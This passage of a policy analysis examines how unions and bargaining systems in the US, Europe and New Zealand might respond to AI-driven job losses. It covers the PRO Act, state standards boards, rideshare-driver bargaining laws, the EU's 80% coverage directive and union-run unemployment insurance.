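| Finance | 0.8% |
| Insurance | 1.2% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% |
| Manufacturing | 7.7% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |
| All public employees | 32.9% |

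The manufacturing figure is from *Union Membership Rate in U.S. Held Steady in 2025*, a summary of the same government survey by the law firm Amundsen Davis. At the insurance industry's average membership rate, about 12 of an American insurer's 1,000 claims handlers would be union members. A tax office or school district whose staff do work equally exposed to AI automation might have hundreds of members.

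European office workers are better protected where industry agreements cover them, but coverage is low in some industries. In the Netherlands, agreements cover 99% of employees in public administration but only 17.4% in specialist business services, according to WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025).

Works council coverage depends mostly on the size of the workplace. In 2015, 41% of German workers had a council, ranging from 9% in small plants to 89% in those with more than 500 staff. A German insurer with 1,000 claims handlers in one place would therefore probably have one. The overall share of workers with a council had barely changed by 2020, at about 40% in western Germany and 36% in the east. The newest count finds a council in only 7% of workplaces, but it counts a small office the same as a large factory.

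### Does automation itself weaken unions?

Several causes of the decline have little to do with automation. In Central and Eastern Europe, union membership collapsed after central planning ended. Britain and New Zealand passed laws in the 1980s and 1990s that weakened industry-wide bargaining. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* attributes the decline to decisions by Congress and the courts that made it harder to form a union.

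Jobs have also moved from factories to services, but that can't explain the whole decline, because membership fell within American manufacturing too, from about 28% in 1983 to 7.7%. Henry Farber and Bruce Western found that most of the decline between 1973 and 1998 came from unionised workplaces losing jobs while non-union ones grew. Unions would have had to recruit many more workers just to keep their share.

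Automation could be one reason the unionised workplaces shrank. Tali Kristal's 2013 study of 43 American industries between 1969 and 2007 found that computers reduced labour's share of income partly by weakening unions. In Emin Dinlersoz and Jeremy Greenwood's model, unions gain most from organising unskilled workers, so they shrink when new technology makes skilled workers more valuable. But employers may also have bought computers to rely less on union members, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect.

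Comparisons between countries suggest that technology alone doesn't determine union density. Canadian employers had access to the same machines as American ones, yet density in Canada fell only from 30.1% to 28.3% between 2000 and 2024. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, and its density rose from 9.8% in 2010 to 13% in 2024. Automation can eliminate union jobs, but laws and bargaining systems seem to have a large effect on whether unions make up the lost membership elsewhere.

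AI may even raise union density for a while without helping unions. If 3 million American jobs disappeared in industries where 1.3% of workers are union members, the national rate would rise from 10.0% to 10.2%, because nearly all the lost jobs would be non-union. The OECD observed the same effect in 2020, when non-members lost their jobs in the pandemic more often than members did.

### The PRO Act and the limits of organising one workplace at a time

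The Economic Policy Institute's plan for AI starts with the PRO Act. The bill would fine employers for retaliating against organisers, stop them from permanently replacing strikers, and send a new union's first contract to arbitration if talks fail. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate has never passed it.

The law would help claims handlers who want to form a union, and arbitration would keep an insurer from stalling indefinitely over the first contract. But the law wouldn't settle whether the insurer must bargain over the decision to automate. Company-by-company organising is slow. American unions represented about 463,000 more workers in 2025 than in 2024, although a government shutdown makes the two years harder to compare. They would need to represent about 33 million more to reach the OECD's average coverage, which would take about 70 years at that pace, even if the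 workforce didn't grow.

That is the main argument for sectoral bargaining, which the PRO Act doesn't include. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* recommends that industry agreements set minimum terms and local unions negotiate improvements on them. The Center for American Progress also favours sectoral bargaining.

The Economic Policy Institute supports both kinds of bargaining but thinks unions probably need to organise many more workers before large-scale sectoral bargaining can succeed. It points out that most people covered by an industry agreement would get its benefits without paying dues, so unions could win better terms and still lack the members to enforce or defend them.

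### Why states can't simply introduce sectoral bargaining

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) prevents states from setting up their own bargaining systems for most private employees, a restriction known as preemption. Most of the state reforms that the Center for American Progress (2025) recommends could take full effect only if Congress or the courts lifted this restriction.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes a narrower change. Congress would lift preemption only for bargaining between unions and several employers over AI and related technologies. A state could then require all its insurers to negotiate together over how they use claims software.

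Such a law would need to define clearly what counts as bargaining over AI. Notice, training and limits on monitoring would presumably qualify. Insurers would probably dispute whether a general raise qualifies, even if the union wanted it as a share of AI savings. Severance for jobs that AI replaces seems easier to include, but the two sides could still argue about whether AI caused a particular layoff.

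The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026), a research centre at Harvard, has written a model sectoral bargaining law that states could adopt quickly if the courts struck down the NLRA. While the NLRA stands, states have little room to make their own bargaining rules. New York and California passed laws to let state agencies step in when the federal labour board doesn't act, but courts have blocked New York's law and much of California's.

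### Sectoral bargaining for drivers

States can already create sectoral bargaining for workers who aren't employees under the NLRA. Massachusetts did this for rideshare drivers in 2024. A union that signs up 5% of the state's 70,000 drivers gets a list of the others, and if 25% sign cards, it can represent them all. If the union and the companies don't reach an agreement, either side can ask for mediation after 180 days and binding arbitration 30 days later. The state must approve the result, which then applies to every rideshare company operating there.

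The state certified the first such union in May 2026. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) presents the certification as evidence that states can rebuild workers' power. California has a similar law for about 800,000 drivers, and Illinois's legislature has passed one for 100,000.

These drivers may soon need an agreement about AI, because self-driving taxis compete for the same passengers. A union could use the new laws to demand payments for drivers who lose work. But a self-driving taxi company has no drivers to bargain with, so an agreement might cover Uber and Lyft without binding the competitor that is replacing their drivers.

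The Illinois bill would charge 16 cents per ride to help the union inform drivers and enforce their contract. If a future law applied a similar charge to driverless rides and paid the money to displaced drivers, it would work like the coal miners' royalty, which didn't depend on how many people a mine employed.

### What standards boards could do about AI

For ordinary employees, states can set up standards boards instead. Workers, employers and usually government officials sit on these boards and recommend minimum terms for an industry, and the state then adopts the terms as regulations. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Expanding Sectoral Standard Setting Under NLRA Preemption* (2025) explains that the NLRA generally allows this because the result is a public rule, not a private contract.

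The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Expansive Board* (2026), a model state law, lists automation and AI among the industry-wide problems that make such boards necessary. In Detroit, 150 workers can already petition for a board in their industry. If a state adopted the same threshold for insurance, a petition would need fewer than a sixth of our insurer's claims handlers.

A board could set severance pay for each job that AI replaces. The Supreme Court set a useful precedent in 1987 when it upheld a Maine law that required employers who closed a plant to pay a week's wages for each year of service. The claims handler who would get 24,000 euros under the German social plan would get about 11,000 under the Maine rule.

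The Court stressed that Maine required a one-time payment that needed no continuing administration. A permanent scheme for workers displaced by AI might conflict with federal law on employee benefits, so a board would have to design it carefully. The board would also have to consider whether an insurer could avoid the rule by moving its claims staff to another state. The Harvard centre acknowledges that state boards work better in some industries than others because capital can move.

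It also suggests that states extend the terms of good union contracts to the rest of an industry, much as France does. If one insurer's union won severance for AI layoffs, the insurer would have reason to help the union apply for an extension, because its rivals would then have to pay severance too. But only 1.2% of American insurance workers are union members, so there are few contracts to extend.

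### What the boards have achieved

The existing boards have mostly dealt with pay in low-wage industries.

| Board | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York fast food, 2015 | Recommends wages to the state | A $15 minimum wage |
| Nevada home care, 2021 | Recommends | Helped lead to a $16 minimum wage in 2023 |
| Colorado direct care, 2023 | Recommends | Asked for $25 an hour; the state enacted $17 |
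| Minnesota nursing homes, 2023 | Sets many rules itself | Higher holiday pay and a minimum of $20.50 in 2027, if federal authorities approve |
| California fast food, 2023 | Can raise wages within limits | No wage increase so far |

California's fast-food council has nine members and can raise the industry's minimum wage by up to 3.5% a year. The legislature set that wage at $20, and the council has never raised it. The council's chair resigned in June 2025. When the Economic Policy Institute reviewed the council in 2026, the governor hadn't appointed a successor and the council hadn't met since the resignation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a full-time worker loses about $1,200 in purchasing power for each year the wage stays at $20.

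An AI board that stopped meeting would do even more harm, since vendors may release several new versions of their software before it met again. Minnesota's design avoids some of these problems. Its board has its own staff, must adopt rules every two years and can certify worker organisations to train nursing home employees on their rights. Collective agreements already covered 20–30% of the industry's workers when the law passed, so the board could also work with existing unions.

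The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that unions use such boards to make rules for a whole industry instead of bargaining with employers, and that industry-specific wage laws raise labour costs for everyone. Supporters can reply that employers have seats too, and that the government usually makes the final decision. Colorado's board, for example, got much less than it asked for.

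Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that California's $20 fast-food minimum wage reduced employment in the industry by about 18,000 jobs, but Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy at Berkeley found no job losses and only small price increases. If the first estimate is right, a board that raises pay without also regulating the displacement of workers could speed up automation.

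The law review article *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* raises a legal objection. It argues that courts should strike down state standards meant to fill gaps in federal bargaining law, because otherwise the country would have many labour laws instead of one. The Harvard model would be vulnerable under that test because its text says collective bargaining is poorly placed to deal with AI. For now, though, courts generally let states set minimum standards.

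### New Zealand's year of Fair Pay Agreements

New Zealand went further than any American state, although only about a fifth of its employees belonged to a union. Under a law that took effect in December 2022, a union could start bargaining for a whole industry or occupation with the support of 1,000 workers, or 10% of those the agreement would cover. If talks failed, a public authority could set the terms. Negotiators had to discuss redundancy, which could have included layoffs caused by AI, but the law didn't require them to agree on compensation.

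Employers objected that the agreements would be compulsory and too rigid to suit different kinds of companies. The main business association, BusinessNZ, refused to act as the default negotiator for employers who had no other representative. A new government repealed the law in December 2023, before anyone had completed an agreement.

The law therefore left no evidence about its effects on pay or jobs, but it shows how vulnerable a new bargaining system is before workers have gained from it. The United States had a similar experience with the industry committees it created in 1938. They raised minimum wages in industries such as textiles, but Congress gave them up in the late 1940s in exchange for a higher national minimum wage. Any AI boards that American states create will need to produce results before the next change of government.

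### Europe's 80% threshold

The EU sets a threshold and lets each country decide how to reach it. Under a 2022 directive, a member state where agreements cover less than 80% of workers must create better conditions for collective bargaining and publish an action plan to raise coverage. Only 10 of the 27 members are above 80%, or nine if Slovenia's newer estimate is correct. In November 2025, the EU's Court of Justice rejected Denmark's attempt to annul the whole directive and left these rules in place.

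HR Policy Global, an employers' group, calls 80% coverage unrealistic because union membership has halved and fewer people want to join. But countries can reach it without high membership, as France and Spain show. They need extension of collective agreements, strong employers' organisations or both, and governments may be unwilling to impose these on companies. Under the directive, governments must have a plan but don't have to reach 80%.

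Higher coverage wouldn't automatically give workers a say over AI either. The action plans aim to bring more people under an agreement, whatever it contains. Spain's national framework goes further by calling for AI or digitalisation clauses in new agreements, which reach 92% of employees. If Poland adopted the same framework, it would reach fewer than 12%.

### Unions that pay unemployment benefits

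Unions could also rebuild membership by giving people a reason to join before a collective agreement covers them. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that American unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Sweden and, partly, Belgium already have similar arrangements. Along with Norway, they are the only OECD countries where about half or more of employees belong to a union.

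This has an advantage over most of the other proposals when AI displaces workers. A union that pays benefits stays in contact with the 333 claims handlers after the insurer dismisses them, and it has a financial interest in how quickly they find work. It would also meet workers from companies where it has no members. Handlers at those companies could then learn, before their own employer bought the software, what severance others had won.

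The effect on membership depends on keeping the benefits connected to the union. In Finland, a private fund has offered unemployment insurance without union membership since the 1990s, and union density fell from 73.6% in 2000 to 51.4% in 2024. American unions would also need public money, because benefits financed only by members' contributions could run out if AI displaced many members at once.
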